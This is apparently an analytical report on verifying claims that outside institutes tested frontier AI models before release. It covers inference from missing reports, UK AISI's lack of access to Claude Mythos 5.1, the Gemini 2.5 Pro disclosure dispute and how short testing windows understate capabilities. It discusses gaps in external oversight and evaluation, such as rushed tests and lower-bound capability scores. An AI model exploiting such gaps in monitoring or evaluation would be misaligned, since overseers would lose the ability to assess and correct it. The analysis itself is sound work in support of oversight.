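If p is 0.8, the institute tested 80 of every 100 models released. If it publishes a report after one test in five (c = 0.2), 16 of those 80 models get a report and 64 don't. The 20 untested models have no report either, which leaves 84 models that an outsider can't tell apart. The institute tested 64 of those 84, or 76%, so the lack of a report lowers the probability that it tested a given model only from 80% to 76%.

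If the institute publishes a report after nine in ten tests (c = 0.9), only 8 of the 80 tested models lack one. The same 20 untested models also lack one, so the estimated probability that a model without a report was tested falls to 8 in 28, or 29%. With p at 0.8, this probability is below 50% only if c is above 0.75.

The starting value, p, matters too. If a developer names the institute in its card, p should usually be high, because the institute could contradict the claim and seriously embarrass the developer. With p at 0.95, the probability after silence is 0.94 for c = 0.2 and 0.66 for c = 0.9. If the card refers only to "external testers", there is much less reason to think a particular institute was among them, and p should be lower.

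The formula depends on several assumptions.

The calculation assumes that an institute never reports a test it didn't run, which seems safe. It also assumes that an institute never announces that it did *not* test a model, which is less safe. If UK AISI would announce this in half of such cases, its silence would rule out some of the cases in which there was no test, and with p = 0.8 and c = 0.2 the probability of a test would rise to 0.86. Silence from an institute that readily complains about lost access is therefore weak evidence for the developer's claim.

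The value of c should come from cases involving the same institute, a similar kind of test and, if possible, the same developer. It should also reflect how much time has passed since the model's release. The Sonnet report appeared four weeks after the model did, so an outsider who searched in the first two weeks would have found no report and should have concluded almost nothing from its absence.

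The search also has to be thorough. If a checker reads only titles, the effective value of c is the chance that the institute publishes *and* the checker notices, which may be much lower.

Finally, the formula does not show what the tests found. An institute may be more inclined to keep quiet when its findings are alarming, or when they are dull. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without giving a reason in the report, and that omission is not good evidence that the model was either safe or dangerous.

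Neither p nor c is known precisely. For UK AISI and the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of 2026, c might be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, given the problem of uncounted tests. For UK AISI in most of 2025, and for CAISI's work on unreleased models, c looks close to zero. These are judgements from a handful of cases, but they are enough to show that for most of the period since 2024, a missing report has been weak evidence that no test took place.

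### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The public later learned from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter, that UK AISI had not tested the model.

Suppose an outsider had tried to estimate the probability that UK AISI had tested the model a week after launch, before the newspaper's report. According to Kelly, UK AISI had never before missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model, so 0.9 would have been a reasonable value for p. A week is early for a report, so c might have been 0.1. The formula then gives 0.89. By late October, eight weeks after launch, c might have been 0.8, which gives 0.64. So even after two months of silence, the outsider would have concluded, wrongly, that UK AISI had probably tested the model.

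One wrong answer doesn't discredit the method, since an event with a probability of 11% should happen about one time in nine. But the case exposes a weakness in basing p on Anthropic's past behaviour, which couldn't show that circumstances had changed.

The system card would not have helped much. In its section on external testing, Anthropic writes that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that it also engages external evaluators to test different iterations of the model, with and without training to refuse harmful requests. It says their input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. It thanks the testers as a group and refers readers to later sections for their specific contributions. In the biology pages, it does name Frontier Design Group as a partner for an exercise with biologists and Dyno Therapeutics for two automated tests.

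Nothing in the external-testing section is false on the public evidence, and Anthropic doesn't claim there that UK AISI took part. But a reader who remembered the UK AISI finding in the card for Mythos 5 might still have assumed that the institute was among the "external evaluators". One sentence would have prevented this, but a developer has little incentive to write it, and readers have to compare the new card with the last one to notice the absence.

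Anthropic's launch announcement was a better clue, because it said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This restriction made a British test less likely but didn't rule one out, since UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected US organisations after a government review, as Ticong notes.

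The Cabinet Office's first reply had not settled the matter, but by 25 September UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged on the record that the institute lacked access to the Anthropic model. This is the strongest evidence on the point because it comes from the body that would have done the testing. It is also a case of an institute disclosing that it had not tested a model, which the simple version of the formula rules out.

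Anthropic's reasons are less certain. It didn't answer Kelly's request for an explanation, and it declined to comment to Politico. No public evidence connects the decision on Mythos 5.1 to the incident that UK AISI reported only weeks before the launch, though the timing could suggest that the company was unhappy about the report. Ticong reports that Anthropic responded to the incident by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring. A different explanation for the decision soon appeared.

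### The White House request and its reversal

Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

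The report initially relied on unnamed sources, but Stan recounts that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House didn't reply to Bloomberg or Politico. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1.

It's harder to accept that the policy applied to every new model in the same way. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but missed Mythos 5.1 that same month. American officials may have followed the policy and finished with Astra in time but not with Mythos 5.1, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly.

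The request became public two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported at the time that UK AISI would not get access to the companies' new models, though neither company confirmed this. UK AISI's list has no post named for any of the three. A checker who knew about the request should have lowered p a good deal for these releases before looking at the list, and such news about access can matter more than what an institute does or doesn't publish.

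On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters, whose account appears in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Official confirmation came from the British side a day later. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that Britain had cooperated closely with Washington to preserve the institute's access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

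Narayan was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reversal makes it more likely that UK AISI tested the models that followed, but it doesn't establish that the institute tested any of them or went back to the ones it had missed. On 26 October the institute's list still had no post named for Mythos 5.1.

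### The unpublished American framework

The White House was keeping the rules of its own testing scheme secret while it was limiting British access. On 3 August 2026, a White House official announced that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of the most advanced models' hacking abilities. The official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

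The second omission affects how to interpret silence. If the framework promises developers confidentiality, c is close to zero and a missing American report means almost nothing. If it requires the government to publish a summary, a missing report means a great deal. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether c is low or high.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presents its argument that the executive branch now decides whether a company may release a product and who may use it, and that Congress, the public and outside experts have no oversight of these decisions. Allen adds that the administration has a record of retaliating against AI companies, so the public shouldn't simply trust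 it to act in good faith. As the plaintiff, Protect Democracy is arguing its own side, but the rules it is asking for are much less sensitive than a test's questions or results.

In September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI researcher and commentator Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed very little. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

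The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without disclosing its contents. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it under exemptions for national security, for material that another law protects, and for internal deliberation and legal advice. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

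That is a strong claim for seven pages of rules. It would be easier to accept if the document contained the test tasks or described weaknesses in government systems, which it may. But the government also concluded that it could not reasonably separate any part for release, not even a paragraph on who takes part or how results are reported.

The index lists 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, as messages to AI developers identifying the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release. So officials were dealing with developers about pre-release access at least five weeks before the framework was final. The index doesn't name the developers or the models, or show that anyone tested the models.

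As of 6 November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it. A developer that took part could truthfully write in a system card that its model had gone through the federal government's voluntary review. Readers would know that the review was meant to measure hacking ability, but not how long it lasted, what a model had to do to pass, or whether officials would object if the developer described it too generously.

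## Whether the test came before release: the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

When a developer says that outsiders tested a model "before release", whether the claim is true depends on which date counts as the release, and there are often several possibilities. Company staff may use a model for weeks before anyone else. A few selected customers may get it next, then the public under a label such as "preview" or "experimental", and finally everyone on the terms of a finished product. A test may therefore come after one of these dates but before another.

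The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best documented of its kind. The public could use the model from 25 March 2025, and Google took five months to disclose that UK AISI had received it only after that date.

### What counts as release

The earliest point that could count as release is when a model enters broad use inside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI and xAI gave opposite answers when the institute asked whether outsiders had finished testing by then. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, chose "partial", the option for companies whose outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) came before broad internal use, while other tests could come later.

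When a model is released in stages, a test can come before one release date but after another. On 30 September 2026 Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to a limited group and withheld it from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were selected cybersecurity defenders in what Google calls its Fairwind Program, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their access as free of guardrails. If an outside evaluator had finished testing the model the next day, Google could truthfully have said that the test came before public release, even though people outside the company already had a version without the usual safeguards.

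Labels cause more trouble than stages because "experimental" and "preview" indicate how finished the developer considers a product, not how many people can use it. Gemini 2.0 Pro never got past the experimental label, according to a footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists the company's model cards but has none for that model. If experimental releases don't count as releases, Google never released Gemini 2.0 Pro, and no test of it could have been too late.

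For a checker, the most useful definition of release is the first day any member of the public could use the model, whatever the developer called it. Testing first is meant to find dangers before strangers can run into them or exploit them, and an experimental model can help someone with a cyberattack as easily as a finished one can. A closed trial with a few known customers is different because the developer can watch them and withdraw the model. If the testing took place during such a trial, the checker should say it happened "after selected customers had the model, but before the public did". It also helps to note whether the tester had finished by then or only started.

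### From March to August 2025

Google launched the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, dates free public access to 25 March. TIME reports that Google released the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, a few days before 3 April. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", but it had published nothing about safety tests.

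On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", consisting of internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations". Google later explained that people outside the model's development team carry out assurance evaluations. These people appear to be Google's own staff, so the spokesperson was claiming internal testing, although the word "assurance" might suggest external testing.

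The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was experimental. Doshi said experimental releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Doshi also said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card with the production launch.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had not addressed their questions about whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the British institute, so it would not have been surprising if the answer were yes.

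A model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, when Google began calling the model a preview. PauseAI notes that the card didn't mention outside testing. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow the final version. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the thin card. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the launch, or it might have finished but adopted a policy of holding back the results until all of its users had the model. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests themselves were late or only their publication.

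Google's expanded card of 28 April did mention "third party external testers" but did not name them. In the 9 May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that it was reporting only its internal evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It added that it ran no open-ended assessments of chemical risks itself, but that its outside testers covered chemistry. Readers still did not know who had done this work, when, or what they found.

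A footnote in the May card weakens the "experimental" explanation. Google wrote there that it was renaming the version it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The March experimental model and the April preview were therefore the same version, and the public had been using it for three weeks when the preview's card came out.

Google gave the fullest account of the outside testing in its technical report that summer, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but still didn't name the testers. Paid groups from civil society and business had used Gemini 2.5 Pro (Preview 05-06), not the final version, for "a number of weeks" through AI Studio, Google's website for developers. If 05-06 is a date, as Google's other labels suggest, the version they tested dates from six weeks after the launch.

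On 2 July an MP submitted a written question asking the science secretary for an assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark answered for the department five days later. According to the text reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in continuing discussions with the major developers. Clark welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published but did not say whether Google had complied. UK AISI is part of the department, so officials could presumably have found out when the institute first received the model. But the question was easier to avoid because the MP had asked for an assessment rather than that date.

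On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 UK lawmakers from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul promises. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for safety reports. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each release, and to give exact dates for their work.

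A Google spokesperson told TIME the same day that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. According to TIME, Google said UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

### Google's sentence about UK AISI

Google also sent TIME and Fortune a prepared statement saying that, "as part of our development process", its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google added that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

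Google's claim, read literally, was that UK AISI and others had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, as part of development. Google didn't give a date, a result or a specific version ("Gemini 2.5" is a family of models).

Most people would take the sentence to mean that UK AISI had checked the model before its public release, because development normally comes before launch and Google was answering a complaint about what it had done by the March launch. A later check would not have answered that complaint. But Google can defend the wording, because it kept developing the model after March and produced at least two more versions by mid-June. A check in May, for example, would have been part of the development process but would have come after the first release.

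The sentence was true but misleading about timing. It could lead readers to believe that the test came before release, which Google's own answer to TIME shows is false. TIME's readers were less likely to be misled because the article included the date. Nolan's article in Fortune quoted the statement without the date.

Even the "true" half is only asserted, since UK AISI has no post named after a Gemini model and may have done little with the model it received.

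### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

PauseAI's main charge concerns the promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess a model's risks. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Google made this promise in May 2024.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the kind of model that the promise covered.
3. The promise applied from the day the public could use the model.
4. Google didn't explain whether any government had tested it, even when reporters asked.
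5. So Google broke the promise.

The disagreement is over the third step. Nobody seriously disputes the first two. Google advertised the model as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins", so it is hard to argue that commitments about the most advanced models did not cover it. The fourth step is accurate up to 29 August.

Doshi's explanation implies that the duty to publish begins with the production launch. Some online commentators objected instead that the companies had promised to report publicly on their models but had set no deadline, so a late report would be regrettable but not a breach. At least one of them later agreed that, on balance, Google hadn't fully complied.

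Both objections are fairly strong against the complaint that the card was 22 days late, but much weaker as a defence of Google's silence about governments. The production launch came in June, when the final version went on general release, and Google said nothing about government testing for another two months. In the technical report it described its outside testers as including "civil society and commercial organizations", which might lead a reader to conclude that no government had been involved. The lack of a deadline doesn't do much to excuse the silence either. A company can keep an undated promise late, but it's hard to see how refusing to answer a direct question is compatible with a promise to explain. So even if the promise applied only from the production launch, Google appears to have been in breach of it from June until late August.

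In August Google partly kept the promise. Its quoted replies still didn't mention the American institute, which Fortune had also asked about in April.

PauseAI also makes a weaker charge, that Google violated the "spirit" of a commitment to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Its evidence is that Google published the model card late and that the first edition didn't mention outside tests. But the commitment is about assessing risks, which a company can do on time even if it publishes late. It later emerged that UK AISI received the model after the launch. This is better evidence for the charge, because the institute couldn't have tested the model before release. Even so, "as appropriate" gives Google a lot of discretion over outside evaluations.

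Google never argued its side in detail. In April it called the accusation inaccurate, and in August it told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". Signatories could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but Google didn't invoke this exception in any of its quoted replies. The exception would be difficult to apply to information about whether a government institute had received a model.

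No court or regulator could decide the matter, because the commitments are voluntary. OpenAI also published late, taking the same 22 days to release a safety report for its Deep Research tool, which launched in February 2025. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby; DeepMind is based in London.

### How the date came out

The model card, the technical report, the minister's answer and UK AISI's publications do not show when the institute got the model. The date came from Google's reply to a journalist at TIME. A developer's word is usually weak evidence about its own testing, but this reply deserves more trust than a claim of early access would have, because Google was accused of skipping government testing before release and had nothing to gain from falsely saying that UK AISI got the model only after release. The date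 is still imprecise. "After 25 March" could mean the next day or the middle of the summer, and TIME paraphrased this part of the reply instead of quoting it.

A second method is to check version labels, which doesn't require anyone to answer questions. An outsider could have worked out from the technical report that the unnamed groups did their reported testing on a version from May. That doesn't explain why Google had already mentioned outside testers in the card of 28 April, eight days before the date in that version's label. Perhaps some testers had the new version early or had tried an older one, or perhaps Google was describing its usual practice. Nothing in the card or the technical report shows that outsiders tested the model before 25 March.

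The table shows how the answer changes with the day chosen as the release.

| Day treated as the release | Did UK AISI have the model by then? | Had the unnamed groups tested Preview 05-06 by then? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025: the public can use the "experimental" model | No, according to Google | Almost certainly not |
| 16 April: Google calls it a "preview" and publishes a card | Unknown | Very unlikely |
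| June: general release of the final version | Unknown | Probably |

Google seems to have used the last row. In its survey reply for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it counted access to Preview 05-06 as "pre-deployment" and gave the longest continuous period of access as between three and five weeks. Five weeks from 6 May is 10 June, a week before the date in the label of the latest version the technical report covers (06-17). The reply is therefore defensible if deployment means general release, but someone who had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since March would probably not have understood "pre-deployment" that way.

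### What Google disclosed about later models

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of its launch, 18 November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the announcement by Pichai and DeepMind executives, said that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as sources of independent assessments. This was an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google had given the same names only in August, five months after the launch.

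"Early access" is also clearer about timing than "development process", because it would be a very odd description of access that began after the launch. But Google gave no date and didn't say what UK AISI had done with the model. "Bodies like" leaves open whether any other government institute was involved. Google again released the model "in preview", this time to everyone who used the Gemini app, so people could later have disputed what counted as deployment here too.

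Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the results of the outside tests, but its account of the testing programme refers only to "specialist independent groups", so readers can't match the findings to the organisations in the announcement. The blogger thezvi credited Google for publishing safety results along with the model, but couldn't understand why it didn't name the testing institutions. Google wrote that the groups had tested "a similar earlier version" and that its own evaluations found no material change in capability between that version and the final one. This suggests that the testing began before the launch, though Google gave no dates.

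The same report contains a more helpful definition than the one Doshi used. Google wrote that it carries out a risk assessment for "the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. A preview open to the public would naturally count as an external deployment, which brings Google close to what the lawmakers had asked for. But the sentence covers Google's own assessment and doesn't commit the company to having outside testers finish by then.

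A month later, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". That period includes the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute received only afterwards, so readers can't conclude from this statement that UK AISI tested any particular model before release.

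Google published far more about safety for Gemini 4 Argon, but some of it came after the first outside users got the model in a limited release on 30 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the blog post about it, appeared on 13 October. The report has one section on independent external safety testing and another on work with "other third parties", and its chapter on biological, chemical and nuclear risks also covers outside testing. Separating independent tests from other outside work makes a claim easier to check. A checker should compare any test dates with both 30 September and the day the public got access.

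Google DeepMind's list of model cards dates Argon's card 13 October. The list shows only when Google last updated a card, so the first edition may be older, and anyone who needs the original date has to look for an archived copy. On 23 November the list had no card for Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon, two newer models in the same family.

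## How long the testers had

A test that finished before release may still have been very short. Most test durations published since late 2024 are between three working days and three weeks. They are hard to compare because "a week" can mean different things in different system cards.

### Four measures of time

METR's test of OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 is a useful example because METR gave the dates. It received the model on Tuesday 3 September and evaluated it until Monday 9 September. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 12 September. There are four ways to say how long METR had:

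- The access window, meaning the period in which METR could use the model, was at least six days.
- The working days inside that window came to five, because a weekend fell in the middle.
- The time METR spent on the tests it reported could be more or less than five days' work. Its staff may have worked through the weekend, or lost a day or two to setting up the model.
- The gap between first access and release was nine days.

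The gap between first access and launch is usually the longest of these figures and the least informative, since testers have to hand over their results some time before launch for the developer to read them. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than this for testing, and it gave no formal assessment.

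An access window can also be longer than the time spent testing. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described CAISI's access as a one-week window with "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". A reader who remembers only the week could easily assume CAISI did twice as much red-teaming as it did.

Developers can make testing sound longer by grouping models together. METR had the smaller o1-mini from 28 August, so OpenAI could truthfully have said that METR spent 12 days testing "the o1 models", although METR had the stronger model for only six days.

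In the compilation of testing times introduced earlier, miclchen counts days inconsistently, giving 3 to 9 September as six days but SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, as eight. Including both the first and last days, the periods are seven and eight days. It is safest for a checker to ask the tester when it first had the model and when its results were due, and then count the weekdays.

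### Documented durations

Most of the durations in the table come from miclchen's list of passages from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a figure should check it in the original. At least one attribution is wrong. The list credits "Stein et al." with the statement that UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the statement comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

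| Model and release date | Tester | Stated duration | First access to release | Who gave the duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 9 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | No figure | METR |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | A week | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | No figure | OpenAI (15 days), METR (three weeks) |
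| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Four weeks | OpenAI and METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 15 days | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | At least 11 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One-week window | No figure | Anthropic |
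| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | No figure | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One-week window | No figure | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | No figure | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, preview on 26 June 2026 | METR | None in METR's report | No figure | – |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | UK AISI | None in the system card | No figure | – |
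| Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | No figure | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours | No figure | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | None in METR's list of evaluations | No figure | – |

METR's own publications support most of its rows. For GPT-4.5, METR confirmed on its newsletter page that it received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release. Every duration for a government institute comes from the developer's system card, so by the standard used for other parts of a claim, these durations are only asserted. They are probably accurate, since a developer that wanted to impress readers would be unlikely to invent a test as short as three working days.

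Descriptions of the testing period for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ. UK AISI received the model on Monday 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch. Charnock and colleagues write in one place that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week, and in another that external evaluators had one week of access. These descriptions can all be right, because the seven days included only five working days before launch day. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

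Anthropic wrote that UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.5 began on Thursday 13 November and lasted eight days. These were probably calendar days, which would include six working days. Eight working days would have ended on 24 November, the day of the launch, leaving little time to include the results in the card.

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from under a week for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models shows no such growth, and the shortest documented test, on Opus 4.6, is also the most recent one with a stated length. None of the stated periods reaches the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But the list covers only tests with a disclosed length, and miclchen warns that these may not represent the industry.

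Two documents from the summer of 2026 contain less about timing than their predecessors did. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the versions and information that OpenAI provided but gives no dates, although it had published a dated timeline for GPT-5 a year earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces word for word two sets of findings from UK AISI, one on hacking and one on misalignment. Neither includes a date or duration, though the institute could presumably have included the dates itself. The latest model in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is Claude Opus 5.5, whose entry is dated 22 September, the day of release. It shows that METR worked with Anthropic on the evaluation but not how long METR had.

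A staged launch makes it harder to state the time between testers' access and launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is dated 26 June, when a small group of trusted partners got the model at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. If METR had received the model on 12 June (a hypothetical date), that time would be 14 days for the June launch and 27 days for the July launch.

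Anthropic reported how long contractors spent trying to break through Claude Opus 5's safeguards in hours instead of days. Hours are a better measure of effort, because a week of access could mean one tester or ten. Trajectory Labs spent 100 hours, which is about twelve and a half eight-hour days of one person's work, and 10a Labs spent 16 hours, which is two days. Trajectory Labs got the model to complete one of the forbidden tasks, using prompts tailored to that task, while 10a Labs didn't get it to complete any. This is consistent with more time finding more weaknesses, though the two firms may also differ in skill and method.

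### Fifteen days or three weeks: METR and o3

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR gave the time as "only three weeks" in its own report. If both figures are calendar time, they differ by six days, which is a lot for a test this short.

OpenAI may have counted only working days, which would fit the numbers exactly. The wording fits this less well, because work that "spans" 15 days would normally include weekends.

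Alternatively, the two organisations may have started or stopped counting at different points. OpenAI might have counted from the day it handed over the models to the day METR sent its results, while METR might have included days of preparation beforehand, or of analysis and writing afterwards, when it no longer needed the models.

The test also covered two models, o3 and o4-mini, and METR may not have received both on the same day. It had earlier received o1-mini six days before o1-preview. A similar gap between o4-mini and o3 could explain the discrepancy, since 15 days with the later model would mean 21 days of work overall, but this is only a guess.

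Both figures describe METR's work, but neither is necessarily the length of the access window, and we can't tell from either how long before the launch METR first had the models. A checker should therefore record both figures with their sources and not call the claim contradicted. The dates when METR first had access and when it delivered its results would probably be enough to check the claim.

The card's omission of a warning from METR matters more than the choice of figure. METR said in its report that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that it expected higher scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI's summary of METR's work includes a general remark about accounting for known gaps in such tests, but not the warning that o3 in particular might do better. Someone who read only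 the card would learn that the test took 15 days, but not that METR considered this short.

The American and British institutes tested o3 and o4-mini too. OpenAI named the risks that each institute examined but gave no duration for either.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, published days before o3's release, that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. The report drew on eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, who described having "just days" for evaluations. They said that o3's expected release date had left under a week for testing, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4. They also said that testers had found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the cut in testing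 time "reckless".

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He didn't dispute any of the durations in the quoted reply.

The published record supports much of the story. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the model's launch, which fits the six months the sources remembered. Outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its release. METR later had o1-preview for six days and GPT-4.5 for seven. These were different testers doing different work, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the drop is too large to be explained by how the time was counted.

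The claim that testers had "under a week" with o3 is harder to reconcile with METR's 15 days or three weeks. METR may have had more time than other testers. Or the sources may have meant only the final version. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates, so a tester could have had an early o3 for two weeks but the last one for only a few days. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, because the sources were unnamed and nobody asked them on the record which version they meant.

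METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, so its time for testing OpenAI's models did not keep shrinking after the Financial Times report. Someone who cites that report as evidence about a current model is relying on how OpenAI worked in early 2025.

### What a short window does to a result

To test what a model can do on its own, evaluators put it inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Then they run the tasks and read the records of failed attempts. Some failures happen because the model can't do the task, but others are spurious, for instance because the model sent a command in a format that the scaffold couldn't read or because a tool crashed. The evaluators fix what they can, adjust the scaffold to suit the model and run the tasks again, several times if they have time.

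In an invented example, a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, 30 of them because of a formatting problem, and so scores 40%. If the evaluators fix the problem and the model then completes 20 of those 30 tasks, its score rises to 60%. Evaluators who had to stop after the first round would have reported 40% for the same model.

METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, which is what a safety assessment needs. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when the evaluation ended. METR's scores were therefore only a lower bound on what the models could do.

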